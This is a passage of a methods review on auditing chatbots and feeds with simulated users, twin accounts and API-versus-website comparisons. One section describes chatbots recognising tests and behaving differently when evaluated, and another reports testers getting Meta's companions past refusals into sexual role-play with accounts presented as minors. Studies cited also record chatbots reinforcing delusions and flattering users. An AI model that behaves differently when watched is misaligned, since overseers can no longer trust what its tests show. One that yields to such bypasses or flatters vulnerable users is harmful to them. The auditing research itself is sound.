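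Stopping a conversation at a failure also hides what would have happened next, including any recovery. The team therefore took 766 conversations that had ended early and continued them to the full ten turns. The average score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.23 points, or 5.4%, and 83.5% of the conversations kept the same pattern of escalation. On this evidence, early stopping made the chatbots look slightly better than they were.

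The instruction to seek failures is harder to correct for. Measuring its effect would require a second set of conversations with the same personas but without that instruction. Until someone runs them, the scores show how the chatbots behave under pressure from a tester who knows what a failure looks like.

SIM-VAIL's averages also give all 30 profiles equal weight, although real users are not spread evenly across them. Suppose a chatbot fails 60% of the time with manic users who glorify their state and 5% of the time with depressed users who want reassurance. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average failure rate of 32.5%. If there are 19 of the depressed users for every manic one, the rate is 7.75%. Nobody has counted how many real users fit each profile.

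Weilnhammer and colleagues call their result a "risk floor". Their 30 profiles are bound to miss some kinds of failure, so the term is reasonable in that sense. But it is misleading about how often failures happen, because real users who are not trying to make a chatbot fail may well encounter fewer of them than the simulator did.

### Simulators measured against people

Two teams have given people and simulated users the same tasks, though nobody in either study was in distress. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service exercises in which a user makes a request, such as returning an order, and a chatbot with access to the shop's database has to carry out the right steps.

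In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same chatbot and changed only the model simulating the user. The chatbot's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of almost nine points could easily reorder a ranking of chatbots.

The team then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, for 18 of the retail tasks. They grouped the tasks by how often the chatbot had succeeded with a simulated customer, measured the gap between that rate and the success rate with people, and averaged the gaps. For Americans, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the chatbot had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. On tasks it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with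 people 30.8% of the time.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably a statistical artefact. "Always failed" meant five failures in five runs, which would happen about a third of the time for a task with a true success rate of 20%. The artefact is unlikely to explain the differences between groups, because the team compared all of them with the same simulated results. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for both the African American and the Indian participants. An auditor who relies on simulators may therefore make the largest errors about the people a company is already most likely to overlook.

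Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Each simulator's score, out of 100, is the average of six measures. Four cover the simulator's conversational style and how it gives information, handles uncertainty and reacts when things go wrong. The fifth compares the chatbot's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people, and the sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the chatbot with people's ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

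The simulators wrote longer messages than the people, were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less. Among people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the chatbot, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and as much as 77.8% of the time with some simulators. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. When the team prompted one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, it became more realistic in some ways, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

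The participants in both studies were themselves acting as customers, following written instructions. Zhou and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. A simulator that explains itself early and clearly probably makes the test too easy, because it gives the chatbot warning signs that a real person in crisis might mention late or never. SIM-VAIL's instruction to seek failures makes the test harder, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

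### Saying "I am 13" or sounding 13

An auditor also has to decide how the persona will reveal who it is. The persona can write "I am 13", or it can imply its age by talking about homework and a strict form teacher.

An auditor can easily vary a stated age, and if the chatbot then behaves badly, its maker can't argue that there was no way to tell how old the user was. But many teenagers will never mention their age, so a chatbot could pass this test and still treat most of them as adults. An implied age is closer to ordinary use, but failures are harder to interpret, because the chatbot may have failed to infer the age or may have inferred it without adjusting its response. An auditor can distinguish these cases by sending the same request with no clue to the user's age, with an implied age and with a stated age.

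People usually reveal their dialect without stating it. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested how well Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, served people who write in different English dialects. Earlier auditors had often paired tweets in African American English with crowdworkers' "translations" into standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that the crowdworkers had also made the text more formal and, in more than 10% of cases, removed swear words. A model that responded worse to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

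They started instead from questions that Amazon had published as examples of what shoppers ask. A rule-based program, built on linguists' records of which grammatical features occur in which dialect, rewrote the questions in five dialects: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The team then made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts, and entered them by hand in Amazon's app.

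Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. Many of the errors came from prompts that left out "is" or "are", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it failed on 25 of 36 (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. A persona that only said "I speak African American English" would probably not have exposed this problem.

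Harvey and colleagues warn against having a language model imitate a dialect, because models exaggerate its features and reproduce outsiders' ideas of the people who speak it. An auditor who tells a model to sound like a 13-year-old or someone with psychosis should have the same worry. Harvey and colleagues also treat results from rewritten prompts as evidence of bias against text in African American English, but say that a claim of bias against Black Americans would need prompts written by people.

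### When the chatbot recognises the test

A chatbot may behave differently if something in the conversation reveals that it is an audit. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines this effect as the gap between a model's behaviour when it recognises a task as a test and its behaviour when the same task looks like ordinary use. The paper cites Anthropic's figures for one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in roughly 9% of transcripts.

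In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that the leading models can often recognise tests, but that it is hard to measure how often. Researchers need transcripts of real use to compare with the tests, and the choice of model that generated those transcripts can change which model appears best at telling the two apart. A prompt that helps one model recognise tests may also leave another doing no better than chance.

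Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a target chatbot recognised the audit. But they could see only what the chatbots wrote, and a chatbot can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. Their targets were also older than Opus 4.7. The long, polite messages that Zhou and colleagues found in simulators may reveal that a user is simulated.

The resulting error could go in either direction. A chatbot that behaves more safely during a test than in ordinary use will look safer than it is. One that responds to the persona as fiction might play along more freely than it would with a real person, and look less safe than it is. Auditors usually have more reason to worry when a test finds no failures. They can read and argue over the transcript of a failure, but if a chatbot behaved well only because of the test, the transcript contains no failure to examine.

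### The objection that such tests are contrived

Companies often object that testers don't behave like real users, much as critics said of the YouTube bots. Meta made this objection after The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described hundreds of test conversations with Meta's AI companions. The chatbots engaged in sexual role-play even when the account was registered to a 13-year-old or the tester began by stating their age and school grade.

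A Meta spokesman called this use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who want to spend hours manipulating it. Meta nevertheless blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play through Meta AI, its main assistant. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

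The figure is worth taking seriously because it comes from real use and the Journal had nothing comparable. But it counts responses, and parents would want to know how many children received them. If teenagers received 10 million responses in a month, 0.02% would be 2,000. Those could have gone to 2,000 teenagers, one each, or to 40 teenagers who received 50 each. The figure also depends on what Meta counts as sexual and, presumably, on which accounts list an age under 18. Gizmodo doubted that such use was so rare, given the booming market for sexual chatbots, though that market is weak evidence of how minors use Meta's apps.

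The Journal answered that technology companies similarly "red team" their own products, deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and that its findings matched many of the conclusions of Meta's own safety staff. One employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even if the user said they were 13. This note is the stronger part of the answer because it contradicts the idea that someone had to manipulate the product for hours. Meta AI often refused or changed the subject at first, but the testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene, which a determined teenager could also do.

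Meta has since used the method itself. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that contractors working for Meta posed as minors and asked rival chatbots about suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders. Meta defended the project as safety benchmarking, which makes it difficult for the company to dismiss a newspaper's test because the child was invented.

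Simulated users may not write as vulnerable people would. This weakens claims about how common a failure is, but it casts much less doubt on the finding that the failure exists. An auditor can reduce the doubt further by publishing the number of turns each failure took and the messages that led to it, so that readers can judge whether a real user might have written those messages.

### What each kind of persona can support

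When a simulated user states its age or illness, an auditor can make claims about what the chatbot does once it has been told. For example, the auditor can establish whether "the chatbot continued a sexual role-play after the user gave her age as 13" without knowing what proportion of 13-year-olds give their age. When the simulated user only implies the trait, the auditor can make claims only about how the chatbot responds to the particular cues in the messages, and should publish those cues. To extend these claims to everyone with the trait, the auditor needs messages from real people who have it.

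An auditor can use an adversarial simulated user like SIM-VAIL's to show that a chatbot can fail within a certain number of turns and without an openly forbidden request. Comparisons between chatbots are also fair if every chatbot is tested with the same simulator under the same rules, but the auditor should repeat them with a simulator from another developer. A good score means that this simulator did not elicit a failure in these conversations.

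Simulated users built from real symptom profiles can support somewhat broader claims, such as which combinations of symptoms a chatbot tends to miss. But they still depend on the model that puts the profile into words. *SimAI* (2026), a paper on simulating psychiatric patients, makes the general point that safety findings are "conditional on [the simulator's] validity".

Auditors can't use these personas to measure prevalence, but they can find out how much their simulator distorts the results. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tests with simulators, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Nobody should recruit suicidal people to repeat these cases, but clinicians could play some of the personas, and people who have recovered could say which messages they might have sent.

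## How do feed auditors separate personalisation from noise?

Even with realistic personas, an auditor still has to show that the persona caused what the system did. A 16-year-old's feed could differ from a 20-year-old's because of their ages, but any two accounts might have differed just as much. On some platforms, most of the difference between two feeds is unrelated to who the users are.

### Why identical accounts see different things

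*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) lists reasons why two people who type the same query into Google may get different results. Google constantly updates its index of the web, so the time of the search matters. It runs many data centres, and their copies of the index do not always match. It also runs A/B tests, experiments that give some users an altered version to see whether they click more.

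Google also guesses a user's location from their internet address and adds local results. The guess can be wrong. When the team rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, Google sent British results to nine of them. An auditor who had run one persona on those nine machines might have attributed the difference to the persona.

Earlier actions can also affect later results, which Hannak and colleagues call the carry-over effect. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" got results about the shop in Hawaii as well as in Boston. To measure how long this lasts, the team searched for "test" and then "touring" in one browser and only for "touring" in another. When the first browser's searches were less than ten minutes apart, the two browsers shared about seven results out of ten, and some of the results that differed were about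 the Turing test. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. Carry-over lasts much longer in video feeds, where the YouTube bots still encountered far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could produce it too.

Feeds also vary by design. TikTok says it mixes in diverse videos and interrupts repetitive patterns, so even duplicate accounts that do nothing will get some different videos.

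### Twin accounts and the noise floor

Hannak and colleagues removed as much of this variation as they could. They sent each query from all their accounts at the same moment, using the same part of the network and the same data centre, and waited 11 minutes before sending the next. They used Google's ordinary search page because its API sometimes gave different results.

Auditors could not switch off Google's A/B tests, so they measured the remaining noise. To test whether gender matters, for example, they made one male account, one female and one "other", plus a second female account identical to the first. The male and female accounts are twin accounts, which differ only in the factor under study. The two female accounts should get the same results, so any difference between them is the noise floor. Only a difference larger than the noise floor counts as personalisation.

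The team first applied this to 200 real Google users recruited online. Whenever a participant's browser ran a query, the team also ran it from two new accounts with almost no history. Results differed between the participant and a new account 11.7 percentage points more often than between the two new accounts. An extended version of the study, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), reported a figure of 15.8 points for 100 Bing users.

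For the invented accounts, by contrast, only location and being logged in changed the results beyond the noise floor, while stated age, stated gender, past searches, clicks and browsing had no detectable effect. Much of the personalisation the team saw among real users was also tied to location, such as the addresses of nearby shops. But the invented histories were only days or weeks old, and Google may respond differently to years of activity, so an auditor who finds that a persona has no effect has shown only that this much history was not enough.

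TikTok is far noisier than web search. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran 11 control scenarios in which both accounts only scrolled. The two accounts' feeds differed in 66% to 70% of posts, and for one set of comparisons the team treated an overlap of about 35% as the level expected from noise alone.

Suppose, then, that identical accounts share 35% of their videos, and that accounts differing only in stated age share 30%. The effect of age is

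overlap of identical accounts − overlap of twin accounts = 35% − 30% = 5 percentage points.

An auditor without the identical pair would see only that 70% of the videos differed between the twins, and might report that age determines 70% of the feed.

The 5-point effect is a seventh of the most that any factor could remove, which is 35 points because overlap cannot fall below zero. The estimate also depends on having enough pairs. If overlap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 20 pairs of each kind the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/20), or about 3.2 points. A 5-point effect would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance. Reaching two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold, would take 32 pairs of each kind.

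Boeker and Urman mostly used one pair per scenario and ran it about 20 times. This is weaker than using 20 separate pairs, because a chance difference between two accounts can persist from run to run. They found that following a creator changed the feed most, then watching for longer, then liking, although *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) later found that watching had the strongest effect. Results from such small samples are hard to interpret. For example, an account that watched 25% of selected videos drifted from its twin faster than one that watched 75%. Boeker and Urman offer several explanations, including that the 25% pair happened to start further apart.

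### Which settings change a YouTube audit

Auditors' choices about their own bots can also affect the results as much as the persona does. Chandio and colleagues tested such choices on YouTube and judged browser cookies a workable substitute for real accounts. The detailed figures are in their preprint, *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2023).

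Each puppet watched 32 training videos, either fringe ones (such as flat-earth videos) or popular ones on the same topics. It then opened a starting video and followed recommendations for ten steps. YouTube offered at least 40 videos at each step, so there were more than ten quadrillion possible paths. Every path needs its own puppet, because each video watched alters the later recommendations. The team followed five paths per crawl.

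They applied the noise-floor idea to whole crawls. A setting's effect is how much more crawls differed when that setting was changed than when it was kept the same. The table gives this effect for the average number of views of the recommended videos, which indicates whether YouTube was recommending popular or obscure material.

| Choice | What the team compared | Effect, in millions of views (95% interval) |
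|---|---|---|
| Starting video, after popular training | Popular or fringe | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) |
| Starting video, after fringe training | Popular or fringe | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) |
| Training videos, with a popular start | Popular or fringe | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) |
| Training videos, with a fringe start | Popular or fringe | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) |
| Watch history | Kept or cleared | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46) |
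| Depth of crawl | First or tenth step | 5.86 (5.04 to 6.67) |
| Account | Logged in or cookies only | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) |
| Viewing time | All or half of each training video | −0.29 (−0.86 to 0.28) |
| Opening a video | Clicking or loading its address | 0.02 (−0.59 to 0.64) |

Depth mattered most. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. Two auditors who stop at different depths could therefore disagree about whether YouTube favours popular videos, even with identical personas.

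The last three rows matter because real accounts are expensive and one audit can take thousands of hours of machine time. Chandio and colleagues conclude that auditors can rely on cookies, skip the clicking and watch only part of each video. They found no significant difference even between watching 25% and 10%, perhaps because 10% of these long videos still exceeded the 30 seconds that YouTube reportedly requires to count a view. By watching 10%, an auditor could finish an hour-long video in six minutes. They did not vary the number of training videos, so the study does not show how long training should last.

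The savings are less certain than the conclusion suggests. The interval for the effect of logging in extends to 0.99 million views, which is more than the effect of the training videos when the starting video was popular (0.84 million). With only four crawls of each kind, the team could have missed an effect of that size. The comparison also used only popular training videos, which might be why Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose bots mostly copied far-right viewers, found that logging in did matter.

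### Agents compared with themselves

Twin accounts work well for factors an auditor can declare, like a date of birth. But auditors usually give different personas different behaviour too. If the "older" bot also watches gardening videos, a difference in its feed could be due to its declared age or to the videos.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated personalisation from noise on X (formerly Twitter). They wrote 14 personas, taking age, gender, location, race and education from US census data and political outlook from a Pew Research Center typology. GPT-4o read each post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

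Each persona had 80 accounts, for a total of 1,120. Twenty kept the persona's own details. The others changed one thing that X could see or infer: 20 had a different birth date, 20 a name suggesting another gender, and 20 an internet address in another place. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so an account that looked 55 to X might still behave like the 25-year-old in its persona. In the paper's notation, the quantity of interest is

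Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π].

Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, π is the fixed behaviour, and s₀ and s₁ are the original and altered details. E is the average over accounts.

The accounts ran for 24 days from election day in November 2024 and received more than 200,000 posts. For each account, the team subtracted the share of, for example, toxic posts in the chronological feed from the share in X's algorithmic feed, then checked whether the altered details changed this gap. Averaged over all personas, the details changed it very little. Two of the 18 effects were significant at the usual threshold, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

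Effects in opposite directions may cancel out in the averages. If looking older adds 3 points of toxic content for one persona and removes 3 for another, the average is zero. When the team tested each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. That alone is weak evidence, because each persona's 20 unaltered accounts served as the comparison for all three changes, so one unusual group could produce several spurious effects. Morosini and colleagues rely instead on joint tests, which found some effect on all six outcomes, and they call this part of the analysis exploratory.

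Comparing a persona with an altered version of itself removes some of the language model's biases from the result. For example, GPT-4o might like political posts too readily, adding 6 points to the political share of every feed. If the true shares are 40% for the original accounts and 43% for the altered ones, the auditor would record 46% and 49%. Both figures are too high, but the difference between them is still 3 points.

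The bias does not cancel if it affects the two groups differently. If X gives more weight to likes from accounts that look older, the excess might be 6 points in one group and 9 in the other, and the auditor would record 46% and 52%, a gap twice the true difference. The levels also remain wrong, so the auditor cannot tell how much political content a real person would see. Real 55-year-olds also don't behave like 25-year-olds with a false birth date, so the gap between real older and younger users could be much larger than the effect of the date.

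### Topic drift on TikTok

Interests are harder to isolate than a birth date because a bot can only express them through behaviour. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* compares topics instead. The team gave 68 accounts an interest in flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. The accounts ran for up to 16 days and received more than 80,000 different videos.

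In the first group, 32 accounts trained on both cooking and one of the polarising topics. Cooking took over their feeds, and a second round of training on the other topic hardly changed this. Another 32 accounts trained only on one of the polarising topics but still watched any cooking videos that appeared. Over the whole period, the eight accounts trained on climate change received 6 videos about it, compared with 126 for vaccines, 735 for flat-earth theory and 5,117 for US politics. Politics soon made up most of the feed and continued to do so, while cooking eventually overtook flat-earth theory.

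The paper describes this as a neutralising effect on topics prone to misinformation. Another possible explanation is a shortage of suitable videos, since TikTok can recommend only what people upload. The team replies that vaccine and politics hashtags are about equally popular, but a popular hashtag does not guarantee a regular supply of new videos that take the persona's side. The accounts also liked and bookmarked every cooking video they saw, which would have strengthened their apparent interest in cooking.

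The team had four accounts for each combination of topic and stance. Differences among those four could have provided a noise floor, but the main analysis adds their counts together. Chance is unlikely to explain 6 videos against 5,117, but it could more plausibly explain the result for the last group, four accounts that watched both sides of US politics. They received mostly left-leaning videos, and the balance moved slightly further left, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means entirely left-leaning. The team acknowledges that news events could also have caused this shift.

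### How the choice of measure changes the answer

*Auditing the audits* showed that a bot's settings can distort a result. An auditor's choice of what counts as a difference can also reverse a result. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* compares the comments shown to nine left-leaning, eight right-leaning and five untrained accounts under 65 election videos.

For each video, the team measured how much every pair of accounts differed and ranked the pairs from most alike to least alike. It then calculated

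R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1)/4),

where r_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. The same-group pairs provide the noise floor. With nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning accounts, there are 72 mixed pairs and 64 same-side pairs. If every mixed pair differs more than every same-side pair, R is 1, and if politics makes no difference, R is around 0.

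The team first compared which comments appeared in the top ten. R was close to 0 for every video, so the accounts saw practically the same comments whatever their politics. But R exceeded 0.25 for more than a quarter of the videos when the team compared the order of the comments. Hannak and colleagues had found something similar on Google, where logging in left the set of results unchanged but changed the positions of about two of them. If people read only the first few items, an auditor who counts shared items may miss the part of personalisation that users notice.

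Results can also depend on what the auditor measures. In the YouTube study, switching the training videos from popular to fringe changed the average views but not the variety of channels, so an auditor who measured only variety would have concluded that training made no difference.

The type of content that appears most amplified can depend on whether an audit reports relative or absolute changes. On X, toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and political posts made up 38.0%. The algorithmic feed raised these shares by 39.2% and 14.2% respectively in relative terms, which added about 1.5 toxic posts and 5.4 political posts per hundred. The relative change is better evidence of what the algorithm favours, but the absolute change is closer to what a user experiences.

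Chatbot auditors can measure noise by running the same persona many times, but they have to compare scores instead of counting shared items, so the result depends on how strict the scoring is. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 12 of 100 conversations with an adult persona and in 15 of 100 with the same persona aged 15. The 3-point gap has a standard error of almost 5 points, so it could well be chance. If the auditor instead counts replies that don't mention a helpline, the figures might be 40 and 60. That gap is nearly three standard errors and probably real, but it concerns a much milder failure. An auditor who chooses the scoring rule after seeing both results could report either that age matters or that it doesn't.

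## Which version of a chatbot does an audit test?

Repeating a conversation shows how much a chatbot's replies vary by chance, but only for the version the auditor used. A model can behave differently through an API than on the company's website, and perhaps differently again in the account of someone who has confided in it for a year. Researchers often choose the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but the vulnerable people they worry about mostly use the website or the app.

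### What happens between a message and its reply

*Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) describes the "middle layers" of software between a user and a language model, with an imaginary mental-health chatbot as an example. A user writes that they feel overwhelmed. The memory layer adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, which lead a set of therapeutic guidelines to classify the case as a workplace problem. A safety filter then escalates it as possible burnout. An auditor who sent the same words to the bare model would not see the escalation, and one who saw only the final reply could not tell which layer had caused it.

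Consumer chatbots have several layers of this kind, and outsiders can control only some of them.

| Layer | What it does | What an outside tester can do on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Set the chatbot's tone and rules before the user writes anything | Read unofficial copies, which may be incomplete or out of date, but not switch them off |
| Saved memory | Adds facts stored from earlier conversations | Switch it off, but not see how it shaped a given reply |
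| Past chats | Bring in material from old conversations | Switch them off, or use a temporary chat or a new account |
| Age estimation | Guesses whether the user is a minor, so that the service can apply different rules | Choose the age on the account, but usually not see the guess |
| Routing | Sends some messages to a different model | Pick a model from the menu, but not confirm which one answered |
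| Filters | Block or change a message or a reply | See the result, but not the filter |
| Tools | Search the web, for example | Switch them off in ChatGPT and Claude, but only ask Gemini not to search |

An API request skips most of these layers. The developer writes the instructions, and the model has no memory unless the developer builds one. An API test is therefore a good guide to what other companies get when they build apps on a model, but a weaker guide to the maker's own chatbot.

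Some researchers try to rebuild the missing layers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) approximates ChatGPT's website by combining OpenAI's moderation API with a GPT model, because OpenAI offers no API for the website's replies. An imitation like this can include only the layers its builders know about.

### ChatGPT through the API and on its website

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the difference between the API and the ChatGPT website matters for users who are drifting into delusion. The team took 14 opening messages from the SpiralBench benchmark. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and the other four were open-ended, such as a question about whether being shut down feels like anything to the chatbot. They used each message to start 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o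 and GPT-5 through both the API and the website, for a total of 56 conversations.

Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but was not supposed to initiate it. On the website, research assistants copied and pasted messages between the seeker and the chatbot. Two assistants and a judge model then graded every reply for four negative behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength and added up the scores for each behaviour, so a reply with one strong (3) and one mild (1) instance of flattery would score 4 for flattery. The table shows the human graders' average score per turn.

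| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's negative behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, and its score for suggesting help was about 40 times lower through the API. An auditor who had used only the API would have made the product look much worse than it was. GPT-5, by contrast, showed slightly more negative behaviour and less positive behaviour on the website.

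The gap in GPT-4o's negative behaviour is 5.3 points, about 2.7 times its standard error if the two sets of conversations are treated as independent. The gap in GPT-5's negative behaviour is only 0.31 points, or 0.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. GPT-5's positive behaviour differed more between the two routes, by about 1.8 standard errors.

The size of the gap also changed over the course of a conversation. Through the API, GPT-4o began reinforcing delusions and escalating almost at once. On the website it started more cautiously, but after about 15 turns the two were alike. A five-turn audit would therefore have found a larger difference than a 20-turn one. Timing also differed between models on the website. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had about the same total scores for suggesting help, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so increasingly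 towards the end, when the simulated user was usually in deeper trouble.

The results also depended on the topic. On the website, GPT-4o's negative behaviour outweighed its positive behaviour in all five conspiracy conversations, but the reverse was true in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with the original SpiralBench run from mid-August, which used the same 14 openings and judge model. In August, GPT-5's negative behaviour through the API was roughly ten times as intense as its positive behaviour. By October, its positive behaviour was more intense, by a similar order of magnitude. GPT-4o's API results hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a difference in testing method caused GPT-5's reversal.

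Both tests of GPT-5 used the model name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI describes as pointing to whatever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. Auditors can tell from the name to expect changes, but not when a change has happened or how large it was. An August report and an October report could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what looks like the same product.

The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and all the models came from one company. With one run of each opening, the team could not measure how much an opening's result varies by chance. Nobody had checked the simulated user against real conversations. The human graders' scores correlated at 0.52 for positive and negative behaviour overall and at only 0.09 for harmful advice, though the main results held whichever grader the team used.

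The team also reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the API and the website used the same model. Routing might explain part of the difference. OpenAI has said it may move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a slower "reasoning" model, but nothing indicates that it does this for people who request GPT-4o through the API. If it doesn't, an API test would miss a safeguard meant for the users the auditor is imitating.

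Early differences may also have grown over a conversation, because the simulated user responds to each reply. This effect probably did not create the gap for GPT-4o, which was widest at the start. An auditor could separate the effect from the chatbots' own behaviour by also sending both versions a fixed script of user messages.

Later work gives auditors no simple rule for correcting API results. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored models on how readily they endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, its API score was still about 75, but its web score had fallen almost to zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web (35.7) than through the API (15.0). *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave psychological questionnaires to seven models, found the API versions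 less hostile than the web versions, although one might expect companies to restrict their public websites more tightly.

### Can API settings imitate the website?

If the layers only changed a few settings, an auditor could copy those settings and keep using the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested this with seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Between March and May 2026, they asked each system the same questions from nine benchmarks through the API and on the website, five times each. They sent each question to both within seconds, so an update in between was unlikely to explain a difference. On the websites, they opened a new chat for every question and switched off memory, chat history and, where they could, tools.

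The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the website versions, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems scored lower on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Two runs of the same question also agreed slightly less often on the website (94.8% of the time) than through the API (96.9%).

The average includes questions about science and arithmetic, on which most of these systems score above 90% either way. The widest gap was in sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which is more relevant to vulnerable users. The sycophancy benchmark uses posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It pairs each post with a version in which the poster's moral position is reversed, so a chatbot that sides with the poster both times is probably just being agreeable.

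The systems sided with the poster both times in about 21% of pairs through the API and about 33% on the websites. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 27% and 56%. GPT 5.3 Instant was slightly less sycophantic on the website, though that difference could be chance. An API audit of how chatbots respond to someone seeking reassurance could therefore seriously underestimate sycophancy in one product but not in another.

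Testing through the API instead of the website can also change how products compare. Systems' ranks on the two were only moderately correlated, with an average correlation of 0.52. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

The team then tried to make the API behave like the website. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions made the answers less consistent, much as they are on the websites, but barely changed the accuracy gap. The average size of the gap for a system on one benchmark, regardless of direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Adjusting how randomly the model chooses its words had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how long the model reasons had a significant effect in only one of eight tests.

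The copied instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still be a cause of the gap. The team tried the other settings on only two benchmarks, neither of which measured sycophancy. It used only paid accounts and asked standard test questions one at a time, and it could not confirm that a website and its matching API used exactly the same version of a model. Memory was off, though, so it cannot explain the gap. Wang, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report whether they used the website or the API, and not extend API results to the website without evidence that they carry over.

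### The dispute over chatbots' election answers

In November 2026 a company publicly used this distinction to defend itself. In a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Square Group had tested how seven chatbots answered questions about voting. McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), in October 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude did worst, giving wrong or outdated information one time in three.

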